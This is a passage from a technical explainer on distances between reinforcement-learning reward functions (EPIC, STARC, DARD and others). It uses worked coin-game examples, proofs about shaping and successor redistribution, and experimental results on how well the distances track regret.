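One non-linear representative assigns 0 to every optimal action and −1 to every other action. It belongs to the same class as the original reward, since Ψ = 0 meets the condition, and two rewards have the same representative exactly when they have the same optimal actions. U and W both have the representative that is 0 for left and −1 for middle and right, so the distance between them is 0.

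*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives almost the same function in a different way. It averages all the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal, weighted by a chosen prior distribution. In the states the expert visits, the rescaled average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, which is the representative above plus 1. In the remaining states, the average is the same for every action.

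Computing the representative requires finding the optimal actions for each reward, and a major reason to compare reward functions directly is to avoid this work. Anyone who has found the optimal actions can compare those actions without a distance between rewards.

The representative can also change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for left, 0.999 for middle and 0 for right, and another differs only in giving 1.001 for middle. The best action changes from left to middle, and the correlation distance between the representatives is about 0.87. With γ = 0.9, an agent that follows the wrong one of these two rewards loses only 0.01 out of a return of about 10. U and W, whose rewards for middle and right differ by 0.9, still have distance 0.

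When rewards are grouped into classes by their optimal policies, no choice of one representative per class can vary continuously with the reward. Consider rewards that give 1 for left, 0 for right, and an amount for middle that rises toward 1. As long as that amount is below 1, only left is optimal, so these rewards all belong to one class and share a representative. At 1, left and middle tie, and the reward belongs to another class. A representative that varied continuously would have to be the same at 1 as it is below 1, so the two classes would have the same representative.

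Exact ties are common in practice. In a grid where an agent must reach the opposite corner, moving along either axis is equally good in most cells. Even a tiny error in a learned reward will break some of these ties, which puts the learned reward in a different class from the true one even if its best route is just as short.

### Softmax policies show scale

The optimal policy shows only which action is best, whereas a softmax policy with a known β also shows by how much. The softmax policy's probabilities for the three-action example, with β = 5, are as follows.

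| Reward | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| W | 62.0% | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| U doubled | 73.1% | 26.9% | below 0.1% |

The exact loss from taking an action is the logarithm of its probability relative to that of the most likely action, divided by β. For middle under U, this is ln(37.6/62.0)/5 = −0.1, and for U doubled it is −0.2. The probabilities therefore determine every advantage, and the advantages determine the average rewards up to shaping, so a softmax policy leaves only shaping and successor redistribution open. A comparison that removes scale discards information contained in the demonstrator's behaviour.

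Only an observer who knows β can determine the scale of a reward from behaviour, because 2U with β = 5 produces the same choice probabilities as U with β = 10. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that an observer who assumes the wrong β still infers a reward with the correct policy ranking, and that no other error in this model preserves that ranking. For human demonstrators β isn't known, so the scale usually stays undetermined.

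The observer's model of the demonstrator can be much less accurate when only the optimal policies matter. Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action some of the time and takes the optimal ones most often. Suppose the true reward is U, but the demonstrator takes left 50 per cent of the time, middle 20 per cent and right 30 per cent. An observer who assumes a softmax policy correctly infers that left is best, but wrongly infers that right is better than middle.

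Scale can also matter after learning, because rescaling a reward is harmless only if it is the agent's whole reward. For example, adding a penalty of 0.15 on left to U makes middle the best action, but adding the same penalty to 2U leaves left the best.

Maximum causal entropy policies show scale in the same way. Such a policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness at each step, with weight 1/β. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where the soft Q-value Q solves

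Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + (γ/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(S',a'))],

and the sum runs over all actions a' in the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterised all the rewards that lead to a given policy of this kind, for rewards that depend on the state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the next state too, and prove that shaping and successor redistribution are the only ambiguities. Shaping lowers all soft Q-values in a state by the same amount, redistribution doesn't change them, and the probabilities stay the same only if all soft Q-values in each state shift together.

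These policies also weaken the case for looking only at optimal policies, because reinforcement learning can train an agent to follow them. Suppose an agent chooses between room X and room Y, then takes one more action before the run ends. In X, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −10. In Y, both give 0.9. Going to X is optimal. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum causal entropy policy goes to Y 63 per cent of the time, because having two equally good actions adds about 0.69 to Y's value. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the policy goes to X 57 per cent of the time. The two reward functions have the same optimal policies and the same policy ranking, yet the trained agents prefer different rooms. If the policy produced by such training is what matters, a comparison should treat even rescaled rewards as different.

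### Agents that fall short of the optimum

The ranking of non-optimal policies matters when training stops short of the optimum. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on W that settles on right has a return of 9 under W, against a maximum of 10. If U is the true reward, its return is 0. An agent trained on U that fell short by the same amount would have settled on middle, with a return of 9 under U. The representative with values 0 and −1 ranks middle and right as equally bad, because a policy's return under it is minus the expected discounted number of non-optimal actions.

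The problem remains even with perfect training if the agent can't carry out the optimal policy. In the coin game, suppose cashing gives 0. A generous reward gives an average of 1 for a bet after H and −0.2 for a bet after T, while a harsh reward gives 0.2 after H and −1 after T. Under both, it is best to bet after H and cash after T. But an agent that can't see the last throw has to act the same way in both states. Always betting earns 0.4 per step under the generous reward and −0.4 under the harsh one, so the agent should always bet in the first case and always cash in the second. This can't happen with two rewards that rank all policies the same way, because they agree on the best policy within any limited set.

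Demonstrations by less skilled agents can provide information about the reward that optimal behaviour doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that observing such agents alongside an optimal one can greatly shrink the set of compatible rewards. Suppose the optimal agent always chooses left, and a less skilled agent always chooses middle and is known to lose at most 0.2 per step. The reward could still be U, under which middle loses 0.1, but it can't be W, under which middle loses 1.

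## Whether the reward will be used under different dynamics

The views described so far differ first on whether the reward will be used outside one known environment. Successor redistribution and optimality-preserving changes are both defined for particular dynamics, so either can affect behaviour once the dynamics change.

If the coin lands H only 20 per cent of the time, a bet gives 0.2 on average under reward A and 0.8 under reward B, so the optimal actions under the two rewards are opposite. The table also includes reward C, which gives 0.4 for cash after T instead of 0.3.

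| Probability of H | Average for a bet, A and C | Average for a bet, B | Best after T, A | Best after T, B | Best after T, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | cash | bet | cash |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.65 | bet | bet | cash |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | bet | bet | bet |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | bet | cash | bet |

Suppose the true reward is A, but a learner who watched play with the fair coin has settled on B. An agent trained on B with the 20 per cent coin always bets, which returns 2 under A. Always cashing returns 3, and no policy returns less than 2, so the agent has learned the worst policy. The STARC distance between A and B is 0 with the fair coin and 1, its maximum, with the 20 per cent coin.

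Copying the demonstrator would also have produced an agent that always bets. People often learn a reward instead so that they can train a new agent on it when circumstances change, but here the new training gains nothing over copying.

### Any average reward where the dynamics change

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any reward R₁, training dynamics τ₁, new dynamics τ₂, and target number L(s,a) for each state and action, there is a successor redistribution of R₁ under τ₁ whose average reward under τ₂ is exactly L(s,a) for every state and action whose next-state probabilities differ between τ₁ and τ₂.

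For each state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ, the proof solves two equations whose unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states. The first fixes the average of these rewards under τ₁, which makes the new reward a redistribution of the original. The second sets their average under τ₂ to the target. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

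For a bet in the coin game, let h be the reward when it lands H and t the reward when it lands T. An average of 0.5 with the fair coin requires h + t = 1. An average of L with the 20 per cent coin requires 0.2h + 0.8t = L. Together they give

h = (0.8 − L)/0.6, t = 1 − h.

| Average for a bet at 20% (L) | h | t |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.2 (reward A) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (reward D) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
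| 0.8 (reward B) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3.67 | 4.67 |

All five rewards average 0.5 per bet with the fair coin, so they can't be told apart using recordings of optimal, softmax or maximum causal entropy demonstrators playing with that coin.

Skalse and Abate proved in their 2024 paper that if the dynamics differ for even one action in one state, the rewards that such data cannot separate always include two whose STARC distance under the new dynamics is as close to 1 as one likes. For example, if the coin lands H 20 per cent of the time after H but is still fair after T, we can choose h and t for bets after H so that their new average is 10.3 in one reward and −9.7 in another, leaving the rest of reward A unchanged. The distance between these two rewards, measured as for A and C, is about 0.9998, because the huge payments in one state outweigh everything else.

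Neither theorem limits the size of the payments, which affects how much weight to give the theorems. Changing the coin's chance of landing H from 50 to 49 per cent is enough for them to apply. But a redistribution of A makes cash better than a bet with that coin only if h is above 10.5 and t is below −9.5. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, a bet pays between 0.49 and 0.51 on average, so betting remains best.

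More generally, suppose two rewards have equal averages in training, and let w be the gap between the largest and smallest values of their difference over the next states. Their averages under the new dynamics differ by at most w times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of next states. For A and B at 20 per cent, w is 2 and the total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound is 0.6, which equals the actual gap between 0.8 and 0.2. A small change in the dynamics is therefore dangerous mainly when the learner can return a reward with large terms that cancel in training.

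Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis. If the true reward is probably simple, and the learner looks for simple rewards, the learned reward may transfer well with high probability. This depends largely on whether the two kinds of simplicity match. A learner that minimises the sum of squared payments would return reward D for the fair coin, since that sum is smallest at h = t = 0.5. A learner limited to rewards on states and actions would also return D. The theorem doesn't apply to such rewards because they don't vary with the next state, which leaves nothing to redistribute. D values a bet at 0.5 for every coin, so an agent optimising D always bets with the 20 per cent coin, which is the worst policy under A.

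Comparisons between recordings do better, because a person who prefers the run where the bet lands H shows that h is larger than t. But they still don't determine the rewards of outcomes that first become possible later, such as a slip by a robot that never slipped in simulation. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that nothing can guarantee good transfer if the new environment reaches very different states.

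### Shaping under a new coin and a new discount rate

Potential shaping doesn't have this problem. If the coin lands H 20 per cent of the time, shaping A with Φ(H) = 1 and Φ(T) = 0 gives the following averages.

| State | Bet, shaped A | Cash, shaped A | Advantage of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| after H | −0.62 | −0.52 | 0.1 |
| after T | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

Cash is better by 0.1 in both states, as it is under A itself.

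This safety depends on the discount rate. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner who can't tell shaped copies apart isn't guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if the discount rate changes at all. The only exception is an environment where all actions lead to the same next-state probabilities, as in the ordinary coin game.

The same problem arises in the version of the game where betting throws a fair coin and cashing leaves it as it lies. Suppose the true reward is 0.1 for a bet and 0 for cash, so betting is best at every discount rate. A learner who assumes γ = 0.9 may return a copy shaped with Φ(H) = 3 and Φ(T) = 0. If the agent then discounts at 0.8, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in H earns an extra (0.9 − 0.8) × 3 = 0.3. Cashing in H keeps the coin there and earns 0.3 per step, while betting earns 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the agent cashes in H. Any Φ(H)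 above 2 has this effect at a discount rate of 0.8, but at 0.89 it would have to exceed 20.

### EPIC's test with a moved wall

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts performance after the dynamics change. They used the Point Maze environment, where a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards in one version of the maze and used transitions from that version to measure each reward's distance from the true one. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in that version and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained in the original maze run straight into the moved wall, so their policies don't transfer even if the reward does.

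All the training data came from the true reward. One reward network learned directly from the true reward's values, and another from comparisons between short runs. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) produced two more from an expert's demonstrations. AIRL trains a reward to distinguish the expert from an agent, while the agent trains on that reward. The researchers also built a reward called Mirage to make the distances misleading. The table gives EPIC distances for transitions sampled with random actions and with a mixture of random and expert actions, and mean true returns over nine training runs.

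| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, mixture | Return, original wall | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
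| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, distance separates the good from the bad among the four learned rewards, but it doesn't rank the good ones. With the moved wall, agents trained on the comparison-based reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, and the 95 per cent intervals don't overlap, so the agents trained on the true reward had probably not reached the best policy.

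However, the experiment is a weak test of changed dynamics. Every reward that failed with the moved wall had already failed with the original one, so returns in the original maze would have predicted returns in the new one about as well. A harder test would include a reward that is wrong only for moves the original wall blocks.

The experiment does show that AIRL can learn a good policy alongside a bad reward. The agents that AIRL trained together with its rewards earned returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, close to the returns of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable only on the transitions that AIRL's own agents took. EPIC detected the problem without the need to train a new agent.

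Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random actions seldom reach that state, so under them Mirage seems closer to the true reward than any learned reward. The mixture reaches it more often, which raises Mirage's distance to 0.397. When the researchers sampled only from a tiny square that excluded the goal, the reward learned from reward values had a distance of 0.705, while the state-and-action AIRL reward had 0.558. Such gaps in coverage are more likely in a new environment, since agents may visit states that no sampled policy reached.

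Other experiments compared EPIC with simpler distances on hand-made rewards. For a point moving along a line, EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between rewards that differ only by shaping. Correlating the returns of whole runs gave 0.56 for one such pair, because the starting position varied and shaping added a different amount to each run. A search for the closest equivalent reward gave 0.58 because of errors in the search. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the rewards would have taken about four hours and given results for only one environment.

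### Computing the distance for the new environment

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues reply that depending on the dynamics is not a serious limitation. If the reward will be used in a new environment, one can compute the distance with samples from that environment. Each of the two distances between A and B is then correct for the coin it was computed with. The method also works when only a range of possible dynamics is known. For example, a user who knows only that the coin lands H between 31 and 69 per cent of the time can treat A and B as the same reward.

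The reply fails when nobody can sample the new environment before the agent acts in it. A manufacturer can sample its own test floor, but not every house where its robot will work. Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose a coin lands H once in 1,000 throws and a bet on H pays 1,000. The average payoff is 1, but 100 sampled throws will contain no H about nine times in ten, and the bet will then seem worthless.

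Sampling also adds noise. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance, on a scale from 0 to 2, in the Reacher robot-arm simulation. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, although the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The rewards were in the expected order, but the shaped copy's estimate alone would not have shown that it was equivalent to the true reward.

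The reply helps with measuring a reward but doesn't solve the learning problem. Given the true reward, a distance computed for the 20 per cent coin will show that B is wrong, but it can't help a learner who has only seen the fair coin choose between A and B. A user who knows nothing about the new dynamics can still use EPIC's regret bound. Skalse and colleagues also describe similar distances that leave out the dynamics but have weaker guarantees.

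### Learning from several environments

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity about the reward that the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. Most sources leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments. Amin and co-authors did this in 2017, as did Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in 2021.

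The coin game shows why this works. Suppose a softmax demonstrator with known β plays with two coins. Its choice probabilities reveal, for each coin and each last throw, how much more a bet pays than cash. If x is this difference when the next throw is H, and y when it is T, then a coin that lands H with probability p reveals

g(p) = px + (1 − p)y.

Under reward A, the fair coin gives g = 0.2 and the 20 per cent coin gives g = −0.1. These two values give x = 0.7 and y = −0.3, so g(p) = p − 0.3 for every coin. Under B the second measurement would be 0.5, so measuring −0.1 rules B out. An optimal demonstrator gives less information per coin, but watching one with many coins shows the probability at which it switches between cash and bet. This probability, 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B, determines the ratio of x to y.

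More softmax demonstrators with the same coin would not help, whatever their β, because they all respond to the same averages.

A guarantee in a new environment requires the dynamics to meet two conditions. The first comes from the proof of the transfer theorem, which extends to any number of training environments. For every state and action, the new next-state probabilities must be a weighted sum of those in the training environments, where weights may be negative. Otherwise, some redistribution of reward across next states leaves the action's average reward unchanged in every training environment but can give it any value in the new one. If an action has only two possible next states, any two training environments that assign them different probabilities satisfy this condition for that action.

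The other condition concerns shaping. Softmax data from each environment leave a potential undetermined, and the potentials need not agree. Suppose a reward adds a bonus of 1 to both actions whenever the next throw is H. If the agent can't influence the coin, the bonus never changes the gap between bet and cash, so data from any number of coins can't reveal it. But the bonus does affect behavior in the version where cashing leaves the coin unchanged and betting throws a fair one. After H, cashing then earns 1.3 per step and betting earns 1.0 on average, so the agent stays in H, whereas under A alone it would bet.

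When rewards depend only on states and actions, as in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's setting, one can write the exact condition for two environments in a line. The data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations

γ₁E₁[Φ₁(S')] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(S')] − Φ₂(s), for every s and a,

have only constant potentials as solutions. Each side is what shaping adds to the average reward in one environment, so any other solution is a change that neither demonstrator would reveal.

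In the version where cashing leaves the coin as it lies, suppose γ = 0.9 and the two environments have a fair coin and one that lands H 80 per cent of the time. These two environments are enough, because the equations for cashing imply Φ₁ = Φ₂ and the equations for betting then imply Φ(H) = Φ(T). Demonstrators who share one coin but discount at different known rates also satisfy the condition in this version. In the ordinary game, no pair of coins satisfies it, because betting and cashing give the same equation.

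Counting gives a minimum number of environments. A softmax policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, one for each gap between actions.

| To determine | Numbers needed, coin game | Least number of environments | Numbers needed, 32 states and 4 actions | Least number of environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on states and actions, up to a constant | 3 | 2 | 127 | 2 |
| Reward on transitions, up to shaping | 6 | 3 | 4,064 | 43 |

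Learning a reward on transitions that is safe to use under all dynamics may require demonstrations from dozens of environments, even with perfect data. Far fewer can be enough if the new dynamics resemble the training dynamics.

The learner must also know the dynamics of each environment accurately. Skalse and Abate show that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the dynamics can ruin the inference for the usual models of demonstrators. Suppose the learner who watched play with two coins believes the 20 per cent coin lands H 40 per cent of the time. The same measurements then give x = 1.7 and y = −1.3, so the learner concludes that betting is best only if H comes up more than 43 per cent of the time. With a coin that really lands H 40 per cent of the time, the agent would cash, although betting is best under A.

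## How far distances that remove only shaping and scale misjudge behaviour

The views also differ on what the size of a distance should mean. Skalse and colleagues want it to track regret. By that standard, distances that remove only shaping and scale can fail by putting rewards that call for opposite behaviour close together, or rewards that call for the same behaviour far apart, as EPIC does with A and B, which it places 0.96 apart.

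### Regret as a share of what is at stake

A regret of 0.5 means little by itself, because doubling the reward also doubles the regret. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare regret with the range of returns, the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. They also count regret between any two policies, not only between optimal ones. Suppose the learner is trained on R₂ and regret is measured with R₁. If the learner moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ whose return under R₂ is at least as high, the regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where J₁ is the return under R₁.

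Suppose a learner is guided by reward A and its loss is measured under reward C. Betting only after H and betting only after T have the same return under A, so A permits a move from the first to the second. This move lowers the return under C from 4.5 to 4. Returns under C range from 3.5 to 5, so the move loses a third of the range, the most that any move permitted by A can lose.

A distance d is **sound** if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

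J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

It is **complete** if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies tie under both. The constants may depend on the environment and the distance, but not on the rewards. A small value of a sound distance guarantees that any loss is a small share of the range, and a large value of a complete distance guarantees that some move loses a substantial share.

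A and B show that EPIC isn't complete. With a fair coin, no move allowed under B loses anything under A, so a complete distance between A and B would have to be zero, and EPIC's isn't.

### Why STARC distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Soundness follows from bounding differences in return. A STARC distance compares rewards after removing shaping, successor redistribution and scale. If two of these standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, a policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). A switch between policies that does not lower return under one can therefore lower it under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

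This loss is in rescaled units, so the last step multiplies it by the size of the original representative, which is at most a constant times the range of returns. This bound holds because a reward under which all policies tie consists only of shaping and redistribution, so its representative is zero. Size and range are therefore both norms on the same finite-dimensional space, and any two such norms are within constant factors of each other. This step fails for EPIC because its representative still contains redistribution, which adds to the size without adding to the range.

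Completeness depends on the angle between two rewards. The return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so each reward has a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which its return rises fastest. Skalse and colleagues show that if two rewards are a positive STARC distance apart, the angle θ between their directions is at least a constant times that distance. The occupancy measures contain a small ball. Of the pairs of opposite points on its surface that have equal return under R₂, one pair lies on a line as close as possible to R₁'s direction. Moving between the two corresponding policies leaves the return under R₂ unchanged, but moving one way lowers the return under R₁ by the ball's diameter times the length of R₁'s direction vector times sin θ.

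The constants can be calculated for the coin game when the coin and the first throw are fair. Let g_H and g_T be the average amounts by which a bet pays more than cash after H and after T. Each reward's direction is (g_H, g_T), which is (0.2, 0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.1) for C, so the two directions are 18.4 degrees apart. The STARC distance, measured as before, is the sine of half that angle, or 0.16. For any two rewards in this game, the largest share of the range that a move can lose is between about 0.7 and 2.8 times the STARC distance, unless all policies tie under one of the rewards. For A and C, that largest share is a quarter by A's measure and a third by C's.

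Two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete must agree up to constant factors. Because d₁ is complete, the worst relative regret is at least L₁d₁, and because d₂ is sound, it is at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve substantially on STARC distances.

The constants can be very large in some environments, so they leave more room for improvement than this suggests. Suppose the coin lands T only once in 1,000 throws and the game starts from H. Two rewards both give 1 more for a bet than for cash after T. After H, the first gives 0.001 more for a bet and the second gives 0.001 less. The STARC distance between them, measured as for A and C, is only 0.001, because the large difference after T dominates the comparison. But the agent is in T so rarely that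 the small differences after H add up to slightly more. Under the second reward, always cashing is therefore better than always betting, while under the first, always betting is the best policy and always cashing is the worst. An agent that follows the optimal policy for the second reward loses about half of the range of returns under the first.

One member of the STARC family avoids this problem. It divides each representative by its range of returns, then measures the distance as the range of the difference between the two results. Let f and g be the rescaled returns. If g permits a move from π₁ to π₂, then g(π₁) ≤ g(π₂), so

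f(π₁) − f(π₂) ≤ [f(π₁) − g(π₁)] − [f(π₂) − g(π₂)] ≤ d.

The left side is the relative regret, so U = 1 in every environment. For A and C this distance is 1/3, exactly the worst loss measured by C. The drawback is that computing the distance requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward and for the difference between the two rewards.

### How the same flaw causes errors in both directions

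Two more rewards for the fair coin are a pro-bet reward, which gives 0.1 on average for a bet and −0.1 for cash, and a pro-cash reward, which gives the reverse. Both also add a swing to every bet, giving k more if the coin lands H and k less if it lands T. The swing averages zero, so it is a successor redistribution and doesn't change any policy's expected return.

| Transition | Pro-bet reward | Pro-cash reward |
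|---|---|---|
| bet, lands H | 0.1 + k | −0.1 + k |
| bet, lands T | 0.1 − k | −0.1 − k |
| cash, either side | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the pro-bet reward, always betting returns 1 and always cashing returns −1. The pro-cash reward reverses these returns, so an agent trained on it follows the worst policy under the pro-bet reward and loses the full range of returns. But the payments under the two rewards become more alike as k grows. With uniform draws, the average payment from each state is zero under both rewards, so EPIC's representatives are the rewards themselves. The EPIC distance between them is √(0.02/(k² + 0.02)), which is 0.14 for k = 1 and 0.014 for k = 10.

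One formula explains both this error and the one with A and B. EPIC's representative of any of these rewards has two parts. The average part is the mean payment for each action, which determines the policy ranking. The outcome part is the variation around that mean, which redistribution can change freely. Let s be the average part's share of the squared length of the representative. If two rewards have the same share, the correlation between their representatives is

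ρ = sρ₁ + (1 − s)ρ₂,

where ρ₁ is the correlation between the average parts and ρ₂ is the correlation between the outcome parts. Only ρ₁ matters for behaviour, but EPIC gives it a weight of only s.

| Pair | Share s | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.4% | 1 | −1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Pro-bet and pro-cash, k = 0.1 | 67% | −1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Pro-bet and pro-cash, k = 1 | 2.0% | −1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
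| Pro-bet and pro-cash, k = 10 | 0.02% | −1 | 1 | 0.014 | 1 |

If the outcome parts are unrelated, ρ₂ is near zero and the distance hardly depends on behaviour. With a share of 2 per cent, EPIC would then give a distance of about 0.70 between two rewards that rank all policies alike and about 0.71 between two that rank them in opposite orders.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. Suppose the true reward is the pro-bet reward with k = 1. One learned reward is the pro-cash reward with the same swing, at an EPIC distance of 0.14 from the true reward. Another is the pro-bet reward with the swing reversed, so that a bet pays more when it lands T, at a distance of 0.99. Training on the first produces the worst policy, while training on the second produces the best one.

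DARD and SRRD again give the same distances as EPIC in this game. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the difference in performance between two rewards' policies goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. Any such guarantee must account for the size of the rewards, because the distance between the pro-bet and pro-cash rewards shrinks as k grows while the regret stays at 2.

The coin example generalises. Skalse and colleagues prove that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound in any environment. They take a reward and its negative, make both tiny, and add the same large redistribution to each. This works even in a deterministic environment, because the redistribution can change the rewards of impossible transitions.

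A learned reward could have a similar problem wherever luck causes most of the variation in payments. If daily trading profits swing by thousands of dollars and one strategy earns ten dollars more per day on average than another, a learned reward can reproduce the swings almost perfectly and still rank the worse strategy higher.

### EPIC's bound and its yardstick

None of this contradicts the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC. In the more general version by Skalse and colleagues, which covers any two policies and all dynamics, the bound is

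J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × ‖R₁‖₂ × D,

where D is the EPIC distance. It differs from soundness only in its yardstick, which is the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. For the pro-bet and pro-cash rewards, the size is √(k²/2 + 0.01), and its product with the distance is exactly 0.1 for every k. As k grows, the distance falls, the size rises, and the bound stays the same. The true regret also stays at 2, so the bound is never wrong.

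Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should not be judged against the size of the reward. If the best policy returns barely more than the worst, a loss equal to the whole gap is serious, however large the individual rewards are. With k = 10, the root-mean-square reward is about 7, but the agent's choices can change its return by at most 2.

A defender of EPIC can answer that the range of returns depends on the dynamics, while the size of the reward does not. If the coin may have any bias, EPIC's small distance is mostly correct. The pro-bet and pro-cash rewards have different best actions only when the chance of H is within 0.1/k of one half, which is between 40 and 60 per cent for k = 1 and between 49 and 51 per cent for k = 10. This range narrows as the distance between the rewards shrinks. For any other coin, the swing that the two rewards share determines the best action, so it is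 the same under both.

This reply works only for a user who is uncertain about the coin. If the user knows the coin is fair, the distance of 0.014 shows that the two rewards agree about most other coins, which doesn't help with this one. The reply also doesn't fully account for the overstated distances, because EPIC assigns a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank policies the same way under all dynamics.

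### Random environments

To find out how much this matters outside constructed examples, Skalse and colleagues measured how well distances predict regret in 192 randomly generated environments. Each had 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and each action had about five likely next states. For each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions. Two independent random rewards are almost always nearly unrelated, so every pair would have had a similar distance. To get a wider spread, the researchers moved from the first reward of each pair towards the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the result of each step, which gave 49,152 comparisons.

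For each pair of rewards, they found the optimal policy for each reward and computed its regret under the other, as a share of that other reward's range. They tested how well each distance predicted the average of the two regrets. They combined six ways of removing harmless differences with different ways of measuring size and distance, which produced 223 measures, counting regret itself.

The table gives correlations with regret. Size and distance can both be Euclidean, as in EPIC and DARD. Alternatively, size can be the sum of absolute rewards and distance the sum of absolute differences, with each transition weighted by its probability under the dynamics. The last column gives the worst result among all combinations that removed scale.

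| What the method removes | Euclidean size and distance | Absolute values, weighted distance | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale only | 0.618 | 0.515 | −0.048 |
| Shaping and scale, by EPIC's formula | 0.778 | 0.819 | 0.052 |
| Shaping and scale, by DARD's formula | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Shaping and scale, by value adjustment alone | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Shaping, redistribution and scale, by Value-Adjusted Levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

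The methods in the last two rows both shape the reward with the values of a random policy, and differ only in that Value-Adjusted Levelling then averages over next states. With Euclidean measures, averaging raises the correlation from 0.782 to 0.856. With absolute values and a weighted distance, the correlation is 0.876 without averaging and 0.873 with it, a difference too small to show that either method is better. The 0.876 is also the highest of more than 200 results, so chance probably raised it a little.

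Value-Adjusted Levelling has a clearer advantage in the last column, where its correlation never fell below 0.707, while each of the other methods had combinations with almost no correlation. Those failures came from measuring size with weights and distance without them, so rare transitions counted for little when the method rescaled the reward but in full when it measured the distance. Value-Adjusted Levelling avoids this because its representative gives an action the same reward for every next state, so the weights hardly matter. With the same choice of norms, it did better than EPIC's formula in 40 of 42 cases. Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which is fair for the best combinations but not for the Euclidean ones that people normally use.

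The researchers drew the random reward of every transition independently, so rewards vary as much between the next states of one action as between different actions. This favours methods that average over next states in the comparison. Rewards for real tasks often depend little on the next state, so averaging would remove less of their variation.

The stepwise construction probably helps EPIC. As one reward moves towards another in equal steps, its average part and its outcome part change at about the same rate. EPIC's distance mostly reflects the outcome part, which in this experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to the average part. Pairs like A and B, where only one part changes, would seldom occur. But learned rewards could easily be of that type, since a network may fit the average reward well and the differences between outcomes badly.

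The measure of regret also considers only optimal policies, unlike the one in the theorems. No STARC distance can be complete for this kind of regret. For example, the rewards U and W have the same best action, so there is no regret of this kind between them, but their STARC distance is 0.82. Some of the gap between the correlation of 0.87 and a perfect one may come from this mismatch rather than from faults in the distances.

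### Estimating a distance from samples

The random environments were small enough for exact calculation, but Skalse and colleagues also tested Reacher, a continuous robot-arm simulation. There they trained a neural network to estimate a random policy's values, used those values to compute Value-Adjusted Levelling, and estimated Euclidean sizes and distances from sampled transitions. Identical representatives have distance 0, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

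| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
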